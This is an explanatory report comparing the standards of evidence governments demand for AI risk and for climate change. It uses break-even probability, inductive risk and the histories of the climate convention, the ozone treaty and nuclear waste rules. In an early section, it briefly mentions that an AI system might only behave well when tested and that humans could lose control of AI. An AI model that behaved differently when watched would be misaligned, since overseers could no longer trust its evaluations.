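# Standards of Evidence for AI Risk, Climate Change and Other Long-Term Policy Questions

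## When are two risks being held to different standards?

The dispute over standards of evidence for AI risk is about how much proof governments should require before they act, and whether they ask for more or less than they did for climate change. AI risk covers accidents, misuse and the loss of human control over highly capable systems. Loss of control is the most disputed, because there is no past case of it on a large scale. Climate change is the usual comparison because it is also global and hard to undo, and scientists forecast it before most people could see it.

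Some people in the dispute complain that those who worry about AI must meet a standard of evidence that climate scientists never had to meet. Others complain that claims about AI risk are taken seriously even though they have never passed the tests that climate science passed.

Stéphane Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, argues that AI gets too little attention. Chatonsky, a company director who invests in Australian AI firms, wrote the essay for the Ethics Centre in Australia. He counts forty years of institution-building on climate change, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, the Paris Agreement, hundreds of billions of dollars, and disclosure rules that now bind listed Australian companies. He contrasts this with a few underfunded AI safety institutes, some voluntary commitments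 by developers, and a research community that would fit in one conference hall. "The asymmetry is not principled," he writes, attributing it to the path of least resistance. He wants a UN-sponsored panel for AI modeled on the IPCC, and he wants the burden of proof to fall on people who say everything is fine.

The same essay could also be used to argue the opposite, that AI risk is held to too lenient a standard. Chatonsky grants that the probability of an AI catastrophe is more uncertain than that of climate harm, that experts dispute the mechanism, and that nobody can reliably verify whether a capable system shares its makers' intentions or only behaves well when tested.

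The argument also has a gap, because Chatonsky's inventory measures how much governments have done rather than how much proof they asked for. A government that spends more on climate may have asked for less proof, but it may also have received more proof or had longer to respond. Climate action also met resistance. According to a LessWrong essay, *Governing the Unprecedented*, climate change long looked too abstract and slow-moving to justify aggressive early action. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985 among the debates in which calls for "evidence-based policy" served to delay regulation.

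### The terms

An *evidential standard* is the amount and kind of evidence people demand before they accept a risk as a reason to act. The kind matters as much as the amount. For example, a regulator might accept a computer simulation as evidence of one danger but want recorded injuries for another. A *rhetorical standard* is the tone, comparisons and claims a speaker can use about a risk without losing credibility. Someone who compares a danger to nuclear war may draw no comment on one subject but sound like a crank on another, even when the evidence is equally good.

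The *burden of proof* is the duty to show that something is dangerous, or that it is safe, in order to get the decision one wants. If the evidence is inconclusive, the side with this duty loses.

Under the *precautionary principle*, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Governments have written versions of it into environmental treaties, and in this form it lowers the standard of evidence. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) describes a stronger use, in which regulators often require anyone who wants to pursue a risky activity to prove first that it is safe. This also shifts the burden of proof.

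*Cost-benefit analysis* compares a policy's expected costs and benefits in a common unit, usually money. It can support precaution, though people tend to treat the two as rivals. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* gives the example of an AI system connected to critical infrastructure, where one failure can spread quickly into other systems. An analyst who counts the damage to those other systems may find early intervention cheap by comparison.

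### Why the stakes move the bar

Evidence alone cannot determine how much evidence is enough. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. In his examples, we need more confidence that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of stamped belt buckles is free of defects. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic detonation would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether any of them had consciously thought about the problem that way.

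The philosopher Carl Hempel later named this *inductive risk*, the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas applied the idea to research on dioxins, a family of industrial pollutants. A false positive, in which researchers conclude that a chemical does harm when it does not, leads to overregulation and costs industry money, while a false negative leads to underregulation and harms public health. In a given experiment, moving the threshold of statistical significance makes one error less likely but the other more likely. Reducing both requires a better experiment, such as one with more animals, but a two-year cancer study on 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

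Scientists trade one kind of error against the other when they interpret their data, as well as when they choose a threshold. In 1978 Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a dioxin study that regulators came to rely on heavily. Pathologists have evaluated its slides of female rat livers at least three times and counted a different number of tumours each time. For the 1990 reading, which the paper industry requested, seven pathologists could not readily agree and decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rule based on the result. As Douglas points out, a pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless accepts a greater risk of missing cancers, while one who calls them all malignant accepts a greater risk of false positives.

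Some philosophers, among them Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, objected that scientists should leave the consequences of error to whoever uses the science. On this view the scientist reports a probability and the politician decides whether it is high enough. Rudner's answer was that reporting a probability of *p* already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is *p*. This argument may be too neat. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right to fault it, though she defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Douglas gives the stronger reply that scientists take inductive risks at stages of the work that public decision-makers never see. The dispute matters less for comparing AI with climate, because the question there is what governments should do, and nobody disputes that governments must weigh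 consequences.

Douglas argues that values can help decide which errors to tolerate, but have no direct place in the argument about what is true. If a catastrophe would be awful, that is a reason to act on weaker evidence of it, but not a reason to think it likely. It is easy to confuse the two.

### The break-even probability

A little algebra turns this into a number. Suppose a harm would cause a loss L, and it will happen with probability p if nobody does anything. A policy costs C and removes a share e of the risk. The expected benefit is p × e × L, so the policy is worth having when

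p × e × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (eL).

The right-hand side is the *break-even probability*. Comparing the two kinds of error gives the same threshold. Acting on a false alarm wastes C, while failing to act on a real danger forgoes eL − C, the loss the policy would have prevented minus its cost. Acting is the better bet when p(eL − C) exceeds (1 − p)C, which simplifies to p > C/(eL).

Take a loss of $1 trillion and policies that would each remove a tenth of the risk, so that eL is $100 billion.

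| Cost of the policy | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| $50 million (a reporting rule, say) | 0.05% |
| $1 billion | 1% |
| $100 billion | 100% |

A $100 billion policy would only just repay its cost even if disaster were certain. Every row describes the same danger and the same evidence, so a minister who puts the probability at half a per cent should back the reporting rule and turn down the billion-dollar policy, and those two decisions are consistent. A comparison between AI and climate therefore has to compare policies of similar cost. It is reasonable to ask for more proof before halting AI development than before setting up a greenhouse-gas inventory, because a halt would cost much more.

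The share of the risk that a policy removes, e, deserves as much scrutiny as the probability p. If the billion-dollar policy removes 1% of the risk instead of 10%, its break-even probability rises from 1% to 10%. A contested mechanism is a problem in large part because it makes e hard to estimate. Someone who cannot say how a system would go wrong can hardly say how much of the danger a given rule removes.

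Security analysts use the method because they seldom know p. The IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis* explains that decision-makers need only judge whether the threat is above the calculated threshold. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) applied the method to the extra $75 billion a year that the United States was spending on domestic security after the September 2001 attacks. They assumed, generously, that the money had cut the risk by 45%. If a typical attack does $100 million of damage, the spending breaks even only if it stops 1,667 attacks a year, more than four a day. If the attack is a nuclear device in central Manhattan that does $5 trillion of damage, the spending breaks even if it stops one attack every thirty years. The larger loss lowers the break-even rate by a factor of 50,000.

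The formula leaves out several things that people care about. The first is where p comes from. Chatonsky cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction within thirty years at 10–20%. That is an expert's judgment, with no record of past cases to support it. In the example above, a probability of 10% would justify spending up to $10 billion, while 0.01% would justify up to $10 million. One response, from the economist Tyler Cowen, is to ask for a model that would generate the number. When the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) suggests checking whether the same action is justified under each of them. The $50 million reporting rule is justified at 10% and 0.1%, but not at 0.01%.

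An analyst cannot skip p altogether. Mueller and Stewart quote the security writer Bruce Schneier on worst-case thinking, in which people imagine the worst outcome and then act as if it were certain. Anyone proposing an action must then prove that the worst outcome is impossible, and either side can use this argument equally well. Opponents of a nuclear plant can say that it could melt down, while supporters can say that without it power could run short and society could collapse. People who think AI risk is held to too low a standard of evidence suspect that much of the case for alarm relies on this kind of reasoning.

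The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. In Douglas's dioxin case, one error hurts manufacturers and the other hurts the people who live with the pollution. The formula has no term for rights either, though a person may object to bearing a risk of death that she never agreed to, however much everyone else benefits. It compares money spent now with losses that may arrive decades later, which requires a rule for discounting them. And it treats the decision as made only once, which ignores the fact that a government can repeal a bad rule but can't reverse an extinction.

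### The test for a double standard

Different thresholds for two risks are therefore a double standard only if no relevant difference in cost, loss, reversibility or quality of evidence explains the gap. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* gives a similar list for judging individual AI systems: an assessor must justify the required evidence by reference to the claim, the severity and distribution of error, reversibility and feasible alternatives.

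One airport security decision fails the test. In 2010 the US Department of Homeland Security began to install full-body scanners at a cost of $1.2 billion a year. The Government Accountability Office had called a cost-benefit analysis of the scanners important, but Mueller and Stewart found no sign that the department ever did one. The agencies that oversee nuclear power, aviation and pollution do such analyses routinely. Nuclear analysts also account for deliberate attacks, so the department could not justify skipping the analysis by arguing that terrorism is deliberate and hard to quantify. That leaves no relevant difference to justify holding terrorism to a lower standard of evidence.

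It is harder to tell whether AI and climate change are held to different standards. Chatonsky thinks the evidence about AI is poorer, which is a reason to ask for more before adopting an expensive policy, but he also thinks the possible loss is larger and harder to reverse, which is a reason to ask for less. The standards are also hard to find. Aviation has an explicit one, a failure rate of one in a billion, whereas *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that no major jurisdiction has set an acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that no single body is in a position to form an expert consensus on AI, as the IPCC does for climate change. Anyone who wants to know a government's standard for AI has to infer it from what the government has and has not done.

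It is easier to tell whether an individual is applying different standards, because one can ask them. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave this fault its everyday name, the "isolated demand for rigor", in Slate Star Codex's *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (2014). He imagines Heraclitus, the Greek philosopher who taught that nobody steps into the same river twice, as a cattle rustler in the Old West. Heraclitus tells each rancher that the cow has changed since the rancher bought it and so belongs to nobody, but he expects his banker to recognise him a week after he deposits the proceeds. Alexander also invents a "Science Czar" who rejects study after study supporting the minimum wage, first for weak statistics, then for lack of a randomised trial, then for possible publication bias. The Czar then declares the matter settled by a nonsignificant trend in six Ohio restaurants.

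Alexander checks for a double standard by asking whether the person would make the same demand elsewhere. He does not object to a statistician who is equally strict about everything. The check applies to both complaints. Someone who wants a tested model before any rule on AI should be able to say whether they wanted one before the first rules on carbon. Someone who accepts an expert's 10% guess about AI as sufficient should be able to say whether they would accept a guess of that quality about a danger they do not take seriously.

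A failed check doesn't show which of the two standards is wrong. Each of the Czar's objections to the minimum-wage studies was sound, and he could have been consistent by also rejecting the evidence from the six restaurants.

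## What did governments know when they first agreed to act on climate change?

In June 1992, when governments began signing the UN climate convention, scientists knew why carbon dioxide warms the planet but could not yet prove that human emissions had warmed it. They also could not say whether doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the world by 1.5°C or 4.5°C.

Scientists were studying the physics of the greenhouse effect long before governments agreed to act on climate change. The Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius modelled the effect in 1896, and Charles David Keeling began systematic measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii in the 1950s. Few people outside science paid attention before the late 1980s, according to an essay on climate politics in the magazine Asterisk.

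### From Hansen's testimony to the first IPCC report

On 23 June 1988 the physicist James Hansen, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, testified before a US Senate committee. According to Grist's *A climate hero*, staff had looked for a date when Washington was likely to be hot, and the temperature that day peaked at 101°F. Hansen told the senators that the earth was warmer than at any time since instrumental records began, and that he could ascribe the warming to the greenhouse effect "with a high degree of confidence" (Hansen 1988, *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*).

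Hansen put the chance of an accidental warming of that size at 1%, which became the famous "99 percent confidence". The figure came from comparing recent temperatures with ordinary year-to-year variation, so it supported the claim that the warming was real. Attributing the warming to greenhouse gases took a further step, and Discover's *Endless Summer* reported that other scientists were still hedging on it. The Associated Press reported Hansen as saying that the greenhouse effect could not be blamed for that summer's drought, though such droughts would become more common.

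Governments relied on an international scientific assessment, not on Hansen's word alone. In the same year, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC, with one working group for the science, one for impacts and one for possible responses. According to a newspaper column by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows, 170 scientists from 25 countries met in 12 workshops for the science group, 34 authors wrote up the conclusions, and another 200 scientists reviewed them.

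The IPCC's 1990 *Policymakers Summary* sorted its findings by how sure the scientists were. They were "certain" that a natural greenhouse effect exists, that human emissions were substantially raising the concentrations of greenhouse gases, and that this would warm the earth's surface. They calculated "with confidence" that holding the concentration of carbon dioxide at its 1990 level would require cutting emissions immediately by more than 60%. The rate of warming was only a prediction "based on current model results", which put it at about 0.3°C per decade if nobody controlled emissions, with a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C.

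The panel was much less sure that human activity had already begun to warm the climate. The world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C over the previous hundred years, which was broadly what the models implied, but natural variability could produce a change of the same size. It might explain most of the warming, or might have masked a larger human effect. The panel thought unequivocal detection of the human effect unlikely "for a decade or more". Governments had set up the panel to advise them, and it was more cautious than Hansen, who had told the Senate two years earlier that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate.

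The panel estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, a measure known as *climate sensitivity*. Results from individual models ranged from 1.9 to 5.2°C. Most were close to 4°C, but newer models with more detailed clouds gave lower results. The panel kept the range that scientists already accepted and chose 2.5°C as its best estimate. It acknowledged that scientists were reluctant to pick a single figure, but it needed one to present its forecasts.

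Scientists found no past warm period that resembled the expected future and could be used to check the forecasts. They called the models' treatment of many processes "comparatively crude" and had little confidence in regional forecasts. That was a serious gap, because farmers and city planners need to know about local rainfall and can do little with a global average.

This was poor evidence by the standards of medicine, which rank randomised trials and meta-analyses highest and expert opinion lowest. Nobody can run a randomised trial on the planet. *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Climate Policy* (Gaertner, 2025) argues that climate policy needs a different hierarchy, with room for expert judgment, groups of models and scenario analysis. The 1990 assessment relied on all three, and on physics that almost nobody in the field disputed.

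The same physics was a reason for governments not to wait for detection. The panel calculated that even if all human emissions of carbon dioxide stopped in 1990, about half of the increase people had caused would still be in the air in 2100. The longer governments let emissions grow while they waited for proof, the deeper the later cuts would have to be.

### What the 1992 agreements asked for

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* bars governments from citing a lack of "full scientific certainty" to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This is the best-known statement of the weaker form of the precautionary principle, which does not require polluters to prove that their emissions are safe. Principle 15 does not specify how much evidence is enough, and a government can still reject a measure because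 it costs too much.

The United Nations (1992) climate convention, opened for signature at the same summit, has a similar rule in Article 3.3. Countries "should take precautionary measures" against climate change, and where damage may be serious or irreversible, they should not delay these measures for lack of full certainty. The article adds that climate policies should secure global benefits at the lowest possible cost. It uses "should" where the Rio Declaration uses "shall", but unlike the declaration, the convention is legally binding.

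The preamble to the United Nations text also expresses more certainty about warming than about harm. It states that more greenhouse gas "will result" in additional warming, which "may adversely affect" ecosystems and people. This wording matches the evidence of the time, which was firm on the physics but tentative about the damage.

The convention required little of its members. All had to draw up national programmes, compile inventories of their emissions and cooperate on research. Article 4.2 required developed countries to adopt policies and report on them, "with the aim of" returning their emissions to 1990 levels. Countries faced no penalty for missing that aim. By mid-October 1992 the convention had 158 signatories.

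This policy cost little, so its break-even probability was low and it needed little proof. It therefore only partly supports the complaint that claims about AI risk must meet a standard of evidence that claims about climate change never had to meet. Governments agreed mostly to paperwork, though they did so in response to a danger that nobody had yet detected, based on models that nobody had yet tested against later temperatures.

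The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was the first expensive commitment. It required industrialised countries to cut their emissions to about 5% below 1990 levels by 2012. Months before negotiators finished it, the US Senate voted 95–0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries from commitments or would seriously harm the American economy. The United States never ratified the protocol. The senators' stated objections were about cost and fairness, and better evidence of warming would not have resolved them.

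### How the evidence grew

The panel's view of human influence hardened over the next three decades.

| IPCC assessment | Judgment on the human role |
|---|---|
| 1990 | Observed warming could be largely natural |
| 1995 | The balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence |
| 2001 | Greenhouse gases *likely* caused most of the warming of the past 50 years (a probability above 66%) |
| 2007 | *Very likely* (above 90%) |
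| 2013 | Human influence *extremely likely* the dominant cause since the mid-twentieth century (above 95%) |
| 2021 | Human influence on warming "unequivocal" |

Much of the change came from a new field called detection and attribution. To *detect* a change, researchers show that natural variability would be unlikely to produce it. To *attribute* it, they compare the observed pattern with the pattern each possible cause would leave. A brighter sun, for example, would warm both the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere above it. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere but cool the stratosphere, and the stratosphere has cooled.

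The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* of 1995 reported that "the balance of evidence" suggested a discernible human influence on climate, only five years after the panel's 1990 report had put unequivocal detection at least a decade away. The IPCC (2007) later listed that forecast among the points on which science had overtaken the 1990 report. That judgement is a little harsh, because the 1995 finding was much weaker than unequivocal detection. The panel did not call human influence "unequivocal" until 2021.

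The latest full assessment of the physical science concluded that it is "unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land". Its best estimate of human-caused warming between the late nineteenth century and the 2010s was 1.07°C, essentially all of the warming observed. It narrowed the likely range for climate sensitivity to 2.5–4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

We can also check old forecasts against what happened. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with the temperatures that followed. Ten were consistent with observations. However, a projection combines a model of the climate with a guess about future emissions, and either can be wrong. If the economy grows more slowly than the modeller assumed, the forecast will predict too much warming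 even if the physics is right. The paper therefore also compared how much warming each model produced per unit of *forcing*, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other factors trap. On that measure, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations.

Hansen's 1988 projection shows why the second test matters. His middle scenario overestimated later warming by about half, mostly because he expected more methane and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, refrigerant gases that also damage the ozone layer) than entered the atmosphere. Once Hausfather's team allowed for that, his model did well. The IPCC's 1990 forecast of 0.3°C per decade was also too high. The world has since warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade, at the bottom of the panel's range. The IPCC later noted that the 1990 forecast did not account for the phase-out of CFCs.

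Climate models have passed real tests, but they passed most of them after 1992, when governments first agreed to act. Today's climate science is therefore not the standard of evidence that governments required before acting.

### Why damage is harder to estimate

Forecasts of what warming will cost have a much weaker record. They depend on estimates of how crops, workers and cities will respond to higher temperatures, how well people will adapt, and how rich they will be. In 1991 William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, estimated that the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide would cost the United States about 0.25% of national income. He thought the harms he had left out might raise this to 1%, with 2% as an outer limit.

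Three decades of research have not settled how much economic damage climate change will cause. In its 2022 report on impacts, the IPCC concluded that it could not identify a robust range for global damage because estimates varied widely and their methods were hard to compare. In 2024 Maximilian Kotz and colleagues estimated in *Nature* that climate change would cut world income by 19% within about 25 years. They retracted the paper in December 2025 after critics found that faulty data for one country, Uzbekistan, had distorted the results.

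These figures feed into the social cost of carbon, the estimated present value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, so their weakness affects policy. That does not mean governments should wait. Nordhaus supports a carbon tax, and he called one of his books *The Climate Casino* because he thinks the gamble itself is reason enough to hedge. But someone who says that AI risk lacks the solid evidence behind climate policy should specify which evidence they mean, because the very strong evidence that greenhouse gases warm the planet does not extend to what the warming will cost.

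### Manufactured doubt and honest doubt

As the evidence of warming grew, some people worked to raise the amount of proof that the public and politicians would demand. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer founded the Science and Environmental Policy Project, which disputed mainstream climate science for decades. In a 1991 article with Roger Revelle and Chauncey Starr, he argued that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". This was defensible in 1991, because a drastic policy has a high break-even probability and the IPCC had just said that it could not rule out a largely natural cause. But Singer kept opposing action as that uncertainty shrank.

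The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced this campaign in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). They found that a small group of physicists, several of whom had worked on Cold War weapons programmes, had cast doubt on one danger after another. Frederick Seitz, for example, had run a research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds before he turned to climate. The tobacco industry, which wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product," had learned that it could hold off regulation by keeping the argument going, without having to prove cigarettes safe.

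In a 1996 *Wall Street Journal* article, Seitz accused the IPCC of corrupting its review process. He mainly blamed Benjamin Santer, the lead author of the chapter behind the "discernible human influence" finding, who had edited that chapter after the panel's last scientific meeting. Santer had made the changes in response to reviewers' comments, and the IPCC's officers defended him.

The strongest evidence of bad faith comes from industry's own files. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group of oil, coal and car companies, spent the 1990s telling the public that the role of greenhouse gases was not well understood. But the *New York Times* reported in 2009 that the coalition's own technical advisers had written, in a 1995 draft for its members, that the basic science was well established and could not be denied.

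Not everyone who questions climate claims is doing this. The essay in Asterisk accepts that human emissions are warming the planet and supports cutting them, but criticises what it sees as a later habit of overclaiming. It criticises the use of RCP8.5, a high-emissions scenario that researchers often treated as "business as usual" even though it assumes a sixfold rise in coal use per person by 2100. It also criticises attributing single weather disasters to climate change. One study found that warming had made an Indian heat wave 30 times more likely, which is the kind of figure that makes headlines, yet the heat wave was only about one degree hotter than it would have been in a preindustrial climate. Both numbers can be right, because a small rise in the average makes rare extremes far more common.

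The essay overstates its case in places. According to the essay, the IPCC found no major global shift in hurricanes, droughts, floods or wildfires in its latest assessment. That fits much of the evidence on floods and on the total number of storms. But the IPCC also judged it likely that the share of tropical cyclones reaching the strongest categories has grown over four decades, and it had medium confidence that human influence has worsened some kinds of drought in some regions.

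Its most interesting objection is to Oreskes and Conway's explanation that doubt about the science delayed action. Coal, oil and gas supplied about 90% of the world's primary energy in 1990 and supply about 87% now. Surveys have long found that most people accept climate science but will not pay much to act on it. If these surveys are right, cost held policy back more than doubt did. Differences between countries partly support this. Meadows reported in 1990 that the greenhouse problem had become politicised only in the United States, while much of the later growth in emissions took place in China, where American lobbyists had little influence. Inside the United States, doubt may well have mattered more.

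### Rising emissions and a contested legal finding

Carbon emissions kept growing after the 1990 report and the convention, as Malay Mail (2022) noted in a comparison of the panel's first reports with its latest. In the United States, the rules meant to reduce emissions are now in legal trouble.

Those rules depended on a formal judgment about evidence. The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate pollution from new vehicles that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". This is a precautionary standard, since the agency can act on harm it anticipates. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the act, and in 2009 the EPA issued its *endangerment finding*, which concluded that they met the test. The agency later drew on the same finding for rules on aircraft and on methane from oil and gas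 wells, according to Carbon Brief's *What does Trump's repeal of US 'endangerment finding' mean for climate action?*

On 12 February 2026 the EPA rescinded its endangerment finding and repealed all of its greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. In its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), the agency claims that this will save Americans more than $1.3 trillion.

In August 2025, the EPA proposed repealing its 2009 endangerment finding, relying on a report for the Department of Energy by five scientists who argued that the finding's assumptions were too pessimistic. The National Academy of Sciences disputed their conclusions, and a federal court found that the administration had broken the law in forming the group. The EPA dropped the scientific argument in the final rule. *The legal reasoning behind the endangerment rescission* (Jenks and Dewey, 2026) explains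 that the agency now relies on a new reading of the Clean Air Act, under which "air pollution" covers only local and regional effects. The agency also calls regulation "costly and futile" because American vehicles make no material difference to the global climate. Jenks and Dewey, who work at Harvard Law School and oppose the repeal, point out that the Supreme Court rejected similar arguments in 2007.

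No amount of climate research would refute the futility argument, because it concerns *e*, the share of the risk that a policy removes in the break-even formula, and not the probability of harm. Almost any one country's rule for one sector looks futile by this measure, even if all such rules together would make a large difference.

Seventeen health and environmental organisations sued on 18 February (Jones Day, *Challenges to EPA's Repeal of the 2009 Endangerment Finding*, 2026), and other challengers followed. The case is before the federal appeals court in Washington. By mid-August the court had not set a timetable for the main arguments, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation. On 5 October a panel of the court refused a request from a group of young plaintiffs to suspend the repeal while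 they pursue their challenge (Lotshaw, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*, 2026). The repeal therefore remains in force, but the court has not yet ruled on whether it is lawful.

On 17 September, the EPA repealed part of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants, mostly on technical and cost grounds. It also proposed to rescind the separate 2015 findings that support the remaining rules. National Law Review's *EPA Partially Repeals Power Plant Carbon Rules* (2026) traces the reasoning for that proposal directly to the vehicle decision.

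## How have other distant or unprecedented dangers been judged?

Governments' standards of evidence varied widely across five decisions about remote or unprecedented dangers. The decisions concerned the ozone layer, nuclear waste, asteroids, the first atomic bomb and genetically modified crops. For nuclear waste, American regulators asked for a safety case covering a million years. Physicists went ahead with the first atomic test although nobody had measured the reaction they were worried about.

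### The ozone layer

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs, which manufacturers then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy some of it. CFCs are so stable that they last for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then attacks ozone in a two-step cycle:

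Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and starts again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The chemistry held up, but forecasts of the damage changed considerably. The US National Academy of Sciences' estimate of how much of the ozone layer continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy went from about 7% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979, 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had detected any ozone loss. The ban had a low break-even probability because spray cans had cheap substitutes.

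In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by about 40%. No model had predicted this "ozone hole". Scientists disagreed about whether chlorine or unusual winds had caused it, and the diplomats negotiating a treaty on CFCs left it out of their calculations. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the treaty was based on scientific theories rather than firm data.

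Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It froze CFC use and then required industrialised countries to halve it by 1999. On the same day, a NASA research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found that ozone dropped sharply wherever chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the cycle above, rose. This evidence settled what was causing the hole. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also thinned over the northern mid-latitudes, and within days DuPont, the largest manufacturer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 to phase them out completely.

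For most of this period, people who said that CFCs were harmful had to prove it. DuPont had promised in a 1975 advertisement to stop production if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, and it kept selling CFCs for another 13 years while it waited for that evidence. American law was more precautionary. From 1977, the Clean Air Act let the EPA act if it could "reasonably" anticipate effects on the stratosphere. The agency later relied on much the same wording for greenhouse gases.

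Government estimates that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later compiled put the Montreal Protocol's cost to the United States at about $21 billion and its benefits at about $3.6 trillion, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer. If those figures are right, the protocol was worth signing as long as the theory of ozone depletion had more than about a 0.6% chance of being correct, so even a minister who strongly doubted the theory could reasonably have signed.

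The Montreal Protocol has worked well. Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, and according to a 2022 UN assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The main side effect was that many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases, so governments had to make another agreement in 2016 to limit them.

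The evidence on CFCs in 1987 had similar gaps to the evidence on climate in 1992, yet governments accepted binding cuts to CFCs but not to carbon dioxide. The difference in cost explains much of this, since a few companies made CFCs and could sell the replacements, while the whole economy ran on fossil fuels.

### Nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. In 1985 the EPA required underground repositories to contain their waste for 10,000 years, a period long enough to tell good sites from bad ones but short enough for geologists to make useful predictions. In 2001 it applied the same period to Yucca Mountain in Nevada, where the Department of Energy planned to bury the country's spent fuel. The rule limited radiation from the site to 15 millirem a year for the nearby resident with the highest likely exposure. The average American receives about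 300 millirem a year from natural sources.

The limit covered only the first 10,000 years, when the containers would still be mostly intact. The dose would peak long after that, once they had corroded. In 1992 Congress had told the EPA to follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences on Yucca Mountain, and in 1995 an academy panel found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years. The panel estimated that the local geology would remain stable for about a million years, and recommended assessing the site up to the time of peak risk within that period.

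Nevada sued, and in 2004 a federal appeals court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off because it departed from the academy's advice. In 2008 the EPA kept the 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years and added one of 100 millirem from then until one million years. The change came from a statute and a lawsuit rather than from any discovery that the waste was more dangerous than previously thought.

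The Department of Energy had to show that the repository was safe, but the rules required only a "reasonable expectation" that it would meet the limits, because nobody can prove what will happen to a mountain over a period more than three times as long as our species has existed. The department relied on models of how water would seep through rock and how metal would corrode, though nobody could test the models over the full period. From them, it estimated that the highest average dose would be about 2 millirem a year, far below either limit. In 2015 the technical staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the design met the safety standard, though the department had not secured the necessary land and water rights.

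The Obama administration had already abandoned the project in 2010, largely because of opposition in Nevada, after about $15 billion had been spent on it. Spent fuel remains at dozens of sites around the country, most of them power stations, and the government has paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages for failing to collect it. The million-year standard, which the design apparently met, does not explain all of this. But the long dispute over radiation doses in the remote future did nothing to reduce the smaller and nearer risks of leaving the fuel where it was.

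The United States still has two standards for nuclear waste. A repository in New Mexico for waste from making nuclear weapons opened in 1999 under the 10,000-year rule, which still applies there. This waste is less radioactive than spent fuel, which may justify a different standard, but it contains plutonium, which stays radioactive for far longer than 10,000 years. The standards differ mainly because Congress wrote a separate law for Yucca Mountain.

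### Asteroid impact

No large asteroid has struck a city in recorded history, but astronomers can still estimate the chance of one. The yearly rate of impacts is the number of asteroids on Earth-crossing paths multiplied by the average chance that any one of them hits in a given year. There are about 1,000 near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, each with roughly a two-in-a-billion chance of hitting the Earth per year:

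1,000 × 0.000000002 = 0.000002

That rate is one asteroid impact every 500,000 years. Astronomers use orbital mechanics to calculate the chance of a hit, and telescope surveys to estimate the number of asteroids, including those the surveys have missed. If nearly every asteroid that a telescope picks up is already in the catalogue, few remain to be found. Craters on the Moon provide an independent check. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the danger from asteroids can be estimated in this way, but the danger from AI cannot.

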